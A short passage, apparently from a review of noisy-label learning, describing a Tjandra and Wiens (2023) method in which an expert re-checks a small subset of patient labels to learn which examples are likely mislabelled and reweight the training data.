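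All these corrections work most easily when labels are flipped at random within each group. For errors that depend on features, Sulaiman and Roy describe a different approach by Tjandra and Wiens (2023), designed for settings such as health care. An expert checks the labels of a small subset of patients, for example by reading their charts. The method learns from this subset which kinds of patient tend to have wrong labels, and uses that to weight all the training examples. It assumes nothing about the pattern of the errors, but the expert must not repeat the same errors when checking the labels.
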